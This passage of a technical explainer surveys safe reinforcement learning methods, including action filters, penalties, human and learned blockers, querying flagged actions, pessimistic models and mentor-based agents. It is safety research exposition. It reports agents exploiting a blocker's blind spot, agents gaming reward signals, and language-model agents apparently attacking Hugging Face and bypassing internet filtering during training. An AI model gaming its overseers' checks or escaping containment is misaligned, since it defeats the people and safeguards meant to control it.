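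Storing the substitute's own record, alone or together with the penalised one, helped with projection but hurt with random replacement. Krasowski and colleagues expected such records to suit off-policy algorithms better. On-policy algorithms are designed for data from the current policy, which didn't choose the substitute. The averages combine both types of algorithm, so an engineer should test the choice with the algorithm they plan to use. The experiment didn't include terminal records, so it can't show whether ending the learner's episode would have worked better than a penalty.

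### Indifference to unsafe proposals

*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) places the filter outside the agent. An object detector finds the hazards in each camera image, and the filter uses a formally verified rule to check whether the proposed action is safe. If it isn't, the filter replaces it with a safe action chosen at random.

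For a vehicle approaching an obstacle, their rule checks whether the vehicle could still stop in time after taking the proposed action. Suppose it is travelling at 2 metres per second, can brake at 2 metres per second squared, and proposes to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared for half a second. It would cover 1.13 metres while accelerating and 1.56 metres while braking. The rule therefore permits the acceleration only if the obstacle is more than 2.69 metres away, plus an allowance for detection errors.

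In four test environments, the agents never entered an unsafe state. Hunt and colleagues also prove that if an algorithm converges to the best policy in an environment, adding the filter makes it converge to the best safe policy. They assume that the detection error has a known limit, that the model of the hazards is correct, and that a safe action is always available.

This result describes behaviour with the filter running. At the start of the robot's trip, the long way is the only safe action, so a random choice among safe actions always selects it. Proposing the shortcut therefore leads to the same move as proposing the long way, and both are worth −0.84. The robot can propose the shortcut on every trip and still behave optimally. If standing still were also safe, proposing the shortcut would be worth −2.30, the average of −0.84 and −3.76, and proposing the long way would be better.

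Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, formalize this indifference for projection, which replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one. Many unsafe actions have the same closest safe action, so they all produce the same next state and reward. An accurate value estimate is therefore the same for all of them and for the substitute. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing.

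The indifference becomes dangerous if the designers remove the filter after training, or if its camera fails. A robot that breaks ties at random would then smash the vase on half its trips. Soft actor-critic, which rewards randomness, learns the same 50% probability when the two values are equal. With a temperature of 1, a penalty of 1 point per blocked proposal reduces the probability to 27%, and a penalty of 5 points to 0.7%.

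Penalties don't always have this effect in training. Markgraf and colleagues made the penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and substituted actions, with a weight w. The table shows some of their average results, with the filter treated as part of the environment. TD3 and A2C are standard learning algorithms.

| Task and algorithm | Interventions without penalty | Return without penalty | w | Interventions with penalty | Return with penalty |
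|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, TD3 | 194 | −49.4 | 2 | 46 | −42.8 |
| Pendulum, A2C | 170 | −177.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −24.6 |
| Pendulum, A2C | 170 | −177.1 | 2 | 39 | −156.4 |
| Building energy management, TD3 | 17 | −16.1 | 1 | 0 | −23.1 |
| Navigation, A2C | 57 | −19.5 | 1 | 100 | −50.2 |

In the navigation task, an obstacle always lies between the agent and its goal, so the agent's actions on the best safe route are close to unsafe ones. The penalty should still have reduced the filter's interventions, but they nearly doubled. In theory any positive penalty works, but that doesn't guarantee that a network will learn the right policy. Before removing a filter, engineers can log the proposed actions it still blocks to see how often the agent would have acted unsafely.

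### SAILR: a backup acts while the learner's episode ends

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) presents SAILR, a method for training agents that will eventually work without a filter. When the agent proposes a dangerous action, a backup policy takes over and guides it to safety. The training data records the proposed action with a reward of −1 and marks the episode as ended. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the agent on this data.

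The filter compares the proposal with what the backup would have done. Let R(s, a) be the estimated discounted probability of failure if the agent takes action a and then hands control to the backup. SAILR intervenes when

R(s, a) − R(s, backup's action) > η,

where η is a chosen threshold. With η = 0.05, it permits a 12% risk if the backup's own risk is 10%, but blocks a 20% risk. If the backup is certain to fail, no proposal can be more dangerous, so the filter lets the agent try anything. A rule based on the size of the risk alone would keep intervening with a backup that couldn't help.

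Wagener and colleagues prove that every optimal policy in the edited problem has zero probability of triggering an intervention, given two conditions:

- The terminal reward is negative.
- Every state with a blocked action also has an unblocked one.

The proof relies on ordinary rewards being between 0 and 1, so an agent that always chooses unblocked actions earns at least 0 from any state, which is better than −1. This is a special case of the earlier condition for keeping the constrained optimum, with 0 as the lowest possible value of continuing.

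The comparison with the backup guarantees the second condition whenever η is at least zero, because the least risky action in a state can't be riskier than the backup's choice. If the backup uses actions the agent can't take, such as triggering an emergency switch, designers have to check separately that the agent always has an unblocked action. Other filters may block every action in some states, as in the side room described earlier, and no single finite penalty keeps the agent out of such states in every problem.

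Copying the −1 to a task with different rewards can break the guarantee. For example, −1 was too high for the robot once a cupboard made the long way longer. Rescaling the rewards to between 0 and 1 fixes this. For the robot, this means adding 3 to the reward of every step, including the steps after the goal, and dividing the result by 13. A terminal reward of −1 on that scale is equivalent to k = −43 on the original scale.

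A trained policy is rarely optimal, so Wagener and colleagues also bound the effect of falling short. Let ε be the return that the policy loses in the edited problem, p the size of the penalty, and B the discounted probability that the best policy would trigger the filter. Without the filter, the trained policy has

- a return at most (p + 1/(1 − γ)) × B + ε below the best policy's
- a failure risk at most ε/p above that of the same policy with the filter.

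At γ = 0.99, returns can reach 100. If the policy falls 1 point short and p = 1, the second bound allows an extra risk of 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Raising p to 100 reduces the allowance to 1 percentage point but, if B is 1%, also raises the first term of the possible loss in return from about 1 point to 2. The threshold η also needs care because the bound on the filtered policy's own risk includes η/(1 − γ). With the same γ, even η = 0.01 makes this term 100%, so that bound guarantees nothing either.

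In simulated robotics tasks, SAILR produced a small fraction of the unsafe training runs that standard safe learning methods did. Its policies performed competitively and could run safely without the filter. These results are more encouraging than the bounds, which have to cover the worst case.

### Human blocking in Atari games

In the Atari scheme described earlier, Saunders and colleagues replaced the substitute action's reward with the penalty and let the game continue. Such a penalty must be lower than that reward, by enough to offset any advantage of the state the substitute leads to.

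The experiments compared three conditions in Pong, Space Invaders and Road Runner. Agents without any oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents that had a human overseer at first, then received penalties but no blocking, caused far fewer, but their catastrophe rate never appeared to approach zero. With permanent blocking, first by the human and then by the trained Blocker, there were no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where a catastrophe meant losing a life on the first level, the rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. Blocking didn't appear to slow learning, and those agents earned much higher rewards than the ones that received only penalties.

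The size of the penalty doesn't explain why catastrophes continued in Pong. It was 46 points larger than the best return the agents achieved, so causing a catastrophe could never pay. To find the cause, Saunders and colleagues counted how often a Pong agent with permanent blocking still proposed catastrophic actions:

| How the agent chooses actions | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
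| At random, according to its policy | 0.012 per episode | 0.003 per episode |
| Always the most likely action | 0.079 per episode | 0 |

Always taking the most likely action did not lower the catastrophe rate while the agent was still learning. The rate fell only when learning was switched off, which suggests that the main problem was the forgetting described earlier rather than random choice. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten, so the Blocker had to stay on as long as training continued.

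The agent can also find gaps in a filter. In Road Runner, losing a life at the right moment lets the player repeat the first level and collect more points there than on the harder second level. An early Blocker kept the death rate low for about the first 16 million frames of training. The agent then learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker failed to recognise the danger. Each missed catastrophe gave the agent its true reward, which reinforced the behaviour. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's training data, and the retrained version reduced the death rate by a factor of 20.

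In Pong, the Blocker even stopped an agent that an earlier round of training had rewarded for causing catastrophes. But the catastrophe there was very simple, and the agent attempted it often enough to provide examples quickly. The human time needed is

seconds per judgement × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per example × 120 examples, or about 4.4 hours. Once an agent has learned to avoid the forbidden area, it tries to enter only about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting the same 120 examples from such an agent would take 110 days. Saunders and colleagues conclude that their version of the scheme wouldn't scale to more complex games, where some dangers appear only after long play.

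### When the filter stays on

An agent's indifference to proposing unsafe actions matters less if the filter will stay in place after training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in this case, a perfect filter does not reduce long-run performance below that of the best safe policy. A perfect filter blocks actions that could take the agent out of the viability kernel and leaves all others unchanged. The kernel here includes only states from which the agent can stay safe with certainty, not just with high probability.

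The theorem assumes that such a filter exists, that every training episode starts inside the kernel, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. Under these conditions, the agent stays safe throughout training, and any algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter. If the learned policy's return is within ε of the best return in the filtered environment, its return when deployed with the same filter is also within ε of the best safe policy's return.

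A perfect filter never changes a safe policy, so every safe policy earns the same return with the filter as without it. The executed actions also form a safe policy, whatever the agent proposes. The best return in the filtered environment therefore equals the best safe return.

For the robot, that return is −0.84, so it does no worse with the filter than by taking the long way, but it still gives up the extra value of the shortcut. A filter that also blocks harmless actions can lower the return further, as wrong flags do, and the theorem doesn't cover that case. If the only route carries a 1% risk of breaking a vase, even a perfect filter makes the robot stay where it is, as a very large penalty did.

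Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed point while avoiding four pillars and the surrounding walls. In the Circle task, it earned more reward for driving fast along a circle inside the walls. They compared two filters. One used a learned estimate of whether a state was safe. The other simulated the proposed action followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and checked whether the car could stop.

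One of the baselines was soft actor-critic with an ending at each violation and no other penalty, which makes this a direct comparison between substitution and termination. Over five runs per method:

- The simulating filter allowed no violations during training in either task.
- The learned filter allowed some, but fewer than either baseline.
- The agent whose episodes ended at violations had the most violations in Circle and the second most in Goal, though they became rarer as it learned.

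The filtered agents finished with similar or higher returns. In Circle, agents with the simulating filter learned faster and reached a higher final return than those trained with termination, perhaps because the reward encouraged high speeds that would often have sent an unfiltered car into the wall. The filter sped up learning less in Goal, where the car could often drive straight to its target.

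These results favour substitution when a good filter is available, but building one takes extra work. The violation counts cover only the training of the driving policy, which came after the researchers had used a simulator to train the emergency manoeuvres and the safety estimate. The filter with no violations also needed a simulator at every step, and it relied on a stationary car being safe, which wouldn't be true of an aircraft.

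### Filter in the environment or in the policy

When actions are continuous, such as a speed or a steering angle, designers can treat a projection filter as part of the environment or as the last layer of the policy. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same either way. For algorithms like A2C, which choose actions at random and estimate only the values of states, the training updates are also identical. The updates differ for algorithms like TD3, whose policy outputs a single action and improves by following the slope of a learned value function.

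Suppose the best speed for a car is 4, the filter limits the car to 5, and the current policy proposes 8. If the filter is part of the environment, proposals of 6, 7 and 8 have the same value because they all lead to a speed of 5. The value function therefore has no slope there to move the policy toward lower proposals. If the filter is part of the policy, the algorithm calculates how the executed speed changes with the proposal. That slope is also zero, because lowering the proposal from 8 to 7 leaves the speed at 5. In both designs, the car may stay at 5 without ever trying 4.

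A learned value function is never perfectly flat, however, and its errors can be enough to start the policy updating again. When the filter is in the policy, the zero slope comes from an exact calculation and doesn't go away. This may explain the results with TD3. Without any penalty, the average return for the quadrotor was −49 with the filter in the environment and −66 with it in the policy. In the navigation task, the returns were −34 and −51. Putting the filter in the policy gave a slight advantage only on the pendulum.

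Markgraf and colleagues tried two fixes for training with the filter inside the policy. The first adds the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions to the training loss. In the speed example, this pushes the proposal from 8 towards 5, but the push weakens as the proposal nears the limit, so the policy may never reach 4. The second trains a separate network to predict the sum of these distances over the rest of the episode, which can move the policy into the interior of the safe range. The second worked better in the pendulum, quadrotor and energy tasks, while the first worked better in navigation, where the best safe actions usually lie at the limit.

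With the better remedy for each task, the filter in the policy matched or outperformed the penalised filter in the environment. But training took roughly 3 to 12 times as long, because the algorithm must differentiate through the filter's calculation at every update. Putting the filter in the environment is the easier starting point because it trains faster and works with an unmodified learning algorithm.

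## Querying the real environment for the true reward and next state

Blocking or relabelling the shortcut leaves no record of what it leads to, so further training can't reveal whether the flag was a mistake. To find out, someone has to run the flagged action and record the result.

### Running a flagged step

A query of this kind has five steps:

1. Choose a flagged transition. Flags whose removal could change the best policy come first, because clearing a flag on an action that no good policy takes gains nothing.
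2. Switch off the filter and the relabelling for that step, and execute the action in the real environment or in a sandbox, a copy that behaves the same way but where mistakes do no damage outside.
3. Store the true reward and next state, and let the episode continue.
4. Decide whether to remove the flag.
5. Retrain on the updated records.

The trained robot won't take the shortcut by itself, so an engineer has to bring it to the start and force the move. *An Experimental Design Perspective on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the term "transition query reinforcement learning" for the setting where an algorithm can query the outcome of any action in any state. An engineer can often set a simulator directly to any state, but a real robot has to travel there first.

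The episode continues after the flagged step because the robot also needs an estimate of the next state's value. At c = 3, the true record is (start, shortcut, −3, halfway), and its training target is −3 plus 0.9 times the estimated value of the halfway state. That estimate was left untrained when episodes ended at the vase. If the episode continues, one more move earns the 10 points at the goal, and the target can then settle at its correct value of −3 + 0.9 × 10 = 6.

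If the engineer clears the flag, the old relabelled records must also be deleted. Suppose the replay buffer holds 90 relabelled records of the shortcut, with a target of k = −5, and 10 true ones, with a target of 6. The estimate settles at −3.9, which is below the long way's −0.84, so the robot still avoids the shortcut. It would take the shortcut only if true records made up more than 38% of the total.

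One query is enough only if the outcome doesn't depend on chance. A shortcut with a 5% risk of an accident looks harmless in 19 trials out of 20. Testing for rare accidents also tends to cause them. Showing that the risk is below 1% takes 300 trips. Those trips have a 95% chance of including at least one accident if the true risk is 1%, and a 26% chance if it is 0.1%.

A sandbox has to match the real environment in the respects relevant to the flag. An engineer could put a plastic vase in the hall to see whether the robot hits it, but a light vase may fall from a nudge that the real one would survive. The sandbox may also fail to contain agents built on language models. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) found that its agents had likely carried out an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, which began in a cybersecurity test. According to the Press Trust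 of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI reported in September that an agent in a training run had bypassed internet filtering and queried an outside chatbot. Engineers may therefore need to contain such an agent before executing a flagged action with it, for example by physically disconnecting the test machine from outside networks.

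### What a query can repair

A query can correct a wrong flag. If the camera mistook a shadow for a vase, the robot passes through the hall without breaking anything, and removing the flag recovers the 6.84 points per episode that the robot was losing. In the house with two equal shortcuts, both wrongly flagged, removing either flag recovers the full amount, so one query is enough.

Querying the real environment can also correct a wrong prediction. Suppose a model learned from a handful of examples predicts that the robot will clip the vase when it turns into the hall, but a few real passes show that the robot clears the vase by 20 centimetres. Refitting the model on these passes improves its predictions for this turn and perhaps for similar turns elsewhere.

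The engineer should also correct whatever raised the false flag. For example, if the detector labeled a shadow as a vase, the engineer should add the image to its training data with the right label. Otherwise, the next batch of records will probably contain the same error.

### When a query is worth the risk

The rule in this section is an original derivation and doesn't come from a paper. Let h be the probability that the flagged action causes harm, and L the loss in points if it does. Let D be the gain per later episode if the flag is wrong, and N the number of later episodes. With probability 1 − h, the query clears the flag and the robot gains ND points. With probability h, the query causes the harm, costs L points, and leaves the flag in place. The query is worthwhile on average if

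(1 − h)ND > hL, which simplifies to h < ND/(ND + L).

For the robot, D is 6.84. With 1,000 later episodes and a loss of 10,000 points, a query gains points on average if h is below 6,840/16,840, or about 0.41. If one in four flagged shortcuts really has a vase, h is 0.25, and the average gain is 0.75 × 6,840 − 0.25 × 10,000 = 2,630 points.

| Later episodes, N | Limit on h if L = 1,000 | L = 10,000 | L = 100,000 |
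|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.41 | 0.064 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.064 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.41 |

Queries also use staff time and equipment. If this is counted as a loss of q points per query, whatever its result, the limit becomes (ND − q)/(ND + L). With q = 500, the limit falls from 0.41 to 0.38 in the main example.

The engineer usually doesn't know D. Using the earlier upper bound of 10.84 points would raise the limit to 0.52, which is too permissive if the real gain is smaller, so a low estimate of D is safer. The engineer can estimate h by checking a sample of flags by hand, if the sample resembles the flag in question.

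The rule assumes that later benefits can make up for harm, so it doesn't apply if the harm is irreversible. If the designers can replace a broken vase with an identical one, they can give L a number. If the flagged step could injure a child, no number of parcels delivered later makes up for the injury, and the designers should not run the query in the real environment even if h looks very small. They need either a sandbox in which the injury can't happen or one of the substitutes described below.

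### True rewards and acceptable outcomes

Suppose the vase is real. The robot takes the shortcut and breaks it, and the environment returns a reward of −3 and the halfway state, just as it would if the vase were only a shadow. If the engineer relies on this record alone and removes the flag, the shortcut is worth 6 again and the robot goes back to breaking vases, which the designers added the flag to prevent.

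The true reward and next state may not show whether a transition was acceptable. If the reward omits a harm, a person or a separate sensor has to supply that judgement. The next state may not reveal the harm either, because a state that contains only the robot's position is the same whether or not there are pieces of vase on the floor. The engineer therefore has to check the hall for damage before deciding how to set the terminal flag.

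| What the query finds | The flag | What the robot trains on |
|---|---|---|
| No harm | Remove | The true record |
| Harm that the reward counts in full | Can go | The true record |
| Harm missing from the reward | Keep | k for its values; the true next state only for a model of the environment |

An environment can also return a reward that is high because of the harm. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma et al., 2022) describes a simulated arena where an agent has to collect apples but receives its reward through the distance between two movable blocks. A standard agent learned to push the blocks as far apart as possible. Its reward then stayed high for the rest of the episode, and eating an apple no longer visibly affected it. Querying the environment about pushing the blocks would have returned a very high "true" reward. Road Runner likewise rewarded the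 agent for the catastrophes that the Blocker missed.

Sometimes the query doesn't return the reward. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies tasks in which a separate process, the monitor, determines which rewards the agent can observe. For example, a delivery robot rated by customers gets no rating when nobody is home. Some rewards may never be observable, however often the agent repeats the query.

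### Unknown steps in a learned model

MOReL (Kidambi et al.) flags steps where its learned model may be wrong, and the most direct way to check those steps is to try them in the real environment. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes MOReL as the canonical method for penalising a model's predictions outside its training data.

In theory, the detector marks a state and action as known only if it can guarantee that the model's predicted probabilities are within α of the true ones in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any event. Nobody can check this without the true probabilities, so in practice the program trains four neural networks on the same data and compares their predictions. If any two predictions differ by more than a threshold, the state and action count as unknown and lead to the HALT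 state, which gives a reward of −κ on every later step.

Kidambi and colleagues set κ in their theorem to R_max, the largest absolute reward in the task, which is 10 for the robot. If the shortcut is unknown at c = 3, the robot gets the ordinary reward of −3 for taking it and then −10 at every later step, for a total of −3 − 0.9 × 100 = −93, so it takes the long way. Fang and colleagues show that their virtual terminal signal amounts to the same construction with a HALT reward of zero. The unknown shortcut would then be worth −3, only 2.16 points below the long way.

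The penalty gives the designers an approximate floor on real performance. For any policy, the value predicted in the pessimistic model exceeds the value in the real environment by at most

2R_max/(1 − γ) × (error in the starting distribution) + 2γR_max/(1 − γ)² × α.

If the robot always starts in the same place, the first term is zero and the second is 1,800α. With α = 0.01, a predicted return of −0.84 guarantees a real return of at least −18.84. At γ = 0.99, the same α allows an error of 1,980 points, almost the whole range of possible returns, so the theorem guarantees very little for tasks with long horizons. In the simulated tests, however, the predicted value never substantially exceeded the real one.

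A second result bounds how much reward the pessimism gives up. As the dataset grows, the errors in the model shrink, and the remaining loss is at most

2R_max/(1 − γ) × E[γᵀ],

where T is the number of steps before the best real policy reaches an unknown state and action. If the best policy starts with the unknown shortcut, T is 0 and the bound is 200 points, although the real loss is only 6.84. If the best policy reaches its first unknown step after 50 moves, the bound is about 1 point. An engineer with time for only a few queries should therefore start with unknown steps that a good policy would reach early.

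Kidambi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm restricted to the same dataset can do much better than this. In practice, MOReL scored higher with data from a partly trained policy (3,642 on Hopper and 3,663 on Ant) than with the same amount of data from random behaviour (2,354 and 1,001). In their main comparison, MOReL had the best average score in 12 of 20 combinations of robot and dataset, while the next best method led in 5.

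MOReL doesn't query the real environment, but a larger dataset shrinks its unknown region. An engineer could run the shortcut several times, add the results to the data and retrain the four networks. Once the networks' predictions agree closely enough, the detector marks the shortcut as known, and the ordinary prediction replaces HALT. R-max removes its labels in a similar way, but its agent collects the data itself.

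Removing a label this way is unsafe if the label also marks harm. If the robot breaks the vase in every trial, the networks' predictions soon agree, the shortcut is treated as known, and the robot takes it because its reward is high. Designers should store model uncertainty and harm as separate flags, and let new data remove only the uncertainty flag.

Wendl and colleagues combine learned models with real exploration. Their agent plans with simulated episodes, which end as soon as the cautious policy described earlier takes over. This gives the agent a reason to avoid situations that trigger that policy when it can safely earn more reward elsewhere. The records from the real environment still contain true transitions.

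### Asking a person about imagined behaviour

If the real step is too dangerous, designers can show a person a simulated version and ask whether it would be acceptable. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method for this called ReQueST. It has three stages:

1. The program learns a model of the environment from existing data.
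2. It uses the model to generate imagined behaviour, and a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. A group of neural networks learns to predict these labels, and the cycle repeats until the person is satisfied.
3. An agent plans in the learned model, using the predicted labels as its reward.

The program looks for imagined behaviour where the networks' predictions differ, behaviour unlike the examples already labelled, and behaviour with a very low predicted reward, which adds unsafe cases to the training data. It also looks for behaviour with a very high predicted reward, since some of these predictions may be mistakes. For the vase robot, the networks might predict a high reward for the shortcut because it reaches the goal quickly. The person would see the vase break in the simulation and label the step as unsafe.

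In one test, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a trap. It started far from the trap in training but beside it in testing. Methods that used labels only from real training runs never learned that the trap existed, and their agents failed 75% of the time in the test. ReQueST learned to recognise 100% of the unsafe states without visiting any of them during labelling, and its agent never entered the trap. Reddy and colleagues designed the test to favour imagined states that were out of reach during training, and a program with access to the correct reward supplied the labels instead of a person. The test shows that the method can work under ideal conditions, but it did not measure how well real people would label the examples.

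ReQueST asks a person to judge the transition, which a real query does not do, but it takes the next state from the model. If the model wrongly predicts that the robot misses the vase, the person sees an intact vase and labels the shortcut as good. In these experiments, the model's training data came from random exploration, which may visit unsafe states, though safe demonstrations or records of past accidents could be used instead.

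Rahtz and colleagues tested the method with real people in the 3D apple-collecting arena. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring it while trying to avoid danger, which provided about 10 million frames for the model. Labelling took another 10 hours. The labellers drew a curve between −1 and 1 to rate each moment of a short video generated by the model, instead of choosing one of three labels.

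In a version of the arena with a cliff edge, the method led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than a standard algorithm, and contractors' mistakes caused all of its falls. Removing the runs with falls from the data didn't significantly change the trained agent's safety. The agent ate two of the three apples on average, while the standard agent ate all three but, even in its best case, fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. The standard agent's penalty for a fall was −1, and Rahtz and colleagues report that penalties of −5 and −10 prevented it from learning the task.

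With the three simple labels, the agent barely managed to eat one apple, because only about 10 of the first 500 imagined runs showed it eating one. The method also works best when danger has visible warning signs. An agent can learn to keep away from a cliff because people mark the states near the edge, but a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe as soon as it opens its gripper. Rahtz and colleagues suggest that training on plastic cups might help. They also assume that people can recognise unsafe behaviour when they see it, which may not be true of subtle interference with a future system's reward.

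### Asking for help after a mistake

An agent can make mistakes that only a person can undo. For example, a robot arm that pushes a mug off the table can't continue until someone picks up the mug. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar et al., 2022) calls the resulting states irreversible and introduces PAINT, a method that learns to avoid them and to ask for a reset when the agent enters one.

PAINT uses terminal relabelling with a fixed value. If r_min is the lowest ordinary reward and ε is a small positive margin, every step into an irreversible state has the training target

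(r_min − ε)/(1 − γ).

This is worth slightly less than earning the lowest reward forever. For the vase robot at c = 3 with ε = 1, it would be −40.

A person labels states as reversible or irreversible during the reset. Once an agent has entered an irreversible state, every later state in the run is irreversible too, so the person only needs to find where the change happened. They check the middle of the run first, then search the later half if the agent could still recover there, or the earlier half if it couldn't. Each label halves the part left to search, so a run of 1,000 steps needs about 10 labels instead of 1,000.

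The agent doesn't always stop after flagging a state as irreversible. In a maze with trenches, it moved at random for the rest of the episode once it predicted that it had fallen into one. These random moves gave the classifier more varied examples of irreversible states, and the agent learned less efficiently without them. The true transitions after the flag improve the classifier, while the value estimates still use the fixed target.

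On two simulated tasks in which a robot arm handled objects, PAINT needed 80 and 124 resets over about 3 million steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods. In the maze it needed about 3,260 labels for 200,000 states. Its classifier wrongly marked many recoverable parts of the maze as irreversible, but the route to the goal didn't pass through them, so these errors did no harm and even reduced the area the agent had to explore. If irreversible states first appear late in training, however, the classifier can make mistakes that greatly delay the next request for help. Xie and colleagues didn't test the method on real robots.

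PAINT has to enter irreversible states to learn about them, so it suits only harms that a person can undo. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies harms that nobody can undo. Its agent can ask a mentor what to do before it acts. The agent's success is measured by multiplying the probabilities of avoiding catastrophe in each round, because even one catastrophe is permanent. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 rounds.

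Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking the mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class of policies that an algorithm could learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, they give an algorithm whose rate of questions and shortfall in safety both approach zero as the number of rounds grows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) builds on this model and explains why its standard is unusually strict. The total loss has to approach zero over longer horizons, whereas most learning theory lets the total grow as long as the average loss per round shrinks.

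### An imagined loss and a trusted mentor

All the methods so far need a person or a model to flag particular steps. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes a theoretical agent that is wary of anything sufficiently new. It is a variant of AIXI, the idealised agent described earlier. Its real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its designers make it believe that a large negative reward, −M, is also possible.

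For any event that hasn't happened yet, a program can describe a world that behaves normally until the event and then gives a reward of −M forever. Past experience can't rule out such a world, so the agent has to assign it some probability, and more if the program is short. If the agent already earns close to 1 on every step, trying something new can increase its reward only slightly but might reduce it to −M forever.

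Ebtekar and Cohen measure value as a discounted average reward, which is at most 1. If the agent gives probability q to losing M on every step from now on, its value is at most

(1 − q) × 1 − qM = 1 − (M + 1)q.

Whenever the agent's predicted value is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action. With M = 999, a q of 0.2% is enough to bring in the mentor. The mentor can be a person or a trusted program, and only needs to know a safe action, not to recognise every possible catastrophe. Ebtekar and Cohen expect a similar agent to work with a single "hell" state that gives −M forever. MOReL's HALT state has the same structure.

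The safety theorem concerns events that a short program can recognise, such as "the robot has taken the first move of the shortcut". If that program is K bits long and M is at least 2^(K+C), where C is a fixed constant, the agent never causes the event on its own initiative before a mentor has done so. Each extra bit in the program doubles the M required.

In effect, the mentor runs the real query. Once a mentor has taken the shortcut, the agent has seen a true transition and the step is no longer unprecedented. A larger M requires more precedents. The theorem allows the agent to choose an action that makes the event happen for the nth time only if

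n × log²(n + 1) > M/2^(K+C),

with logarithms to base 2. If M is exactly 2^(K+C), one precedent can be enough. If M is a thousand times larger, the agent can't choose the action until mentors have caused the event 36 times.

To keep the agent from missing good strategies, a mentor also takes over at random. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor, or better, on almost all steps, and that the share of steps controlled by mentors approaches zero. This can take a very long time. With γ = 0.99, after a million steps, the schedule in their proof has a 1% chance of starting a takeover on each step the agent controls. Each takeover lasts about 230 steps, so mentors would still control the agent about 70% of the time.

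No computer can run the agent exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments. The safety guarantee depends on the mentors never causing the harm themselves, and it doesn't stop the agent from building a successor without the same restrictions. The agent also can't tell good novelty from bad, so it may miss harmless opportunities. For example, if M is large and the mentors always take the long way, the agent will never discover that what looked like a vase was only a shadow.
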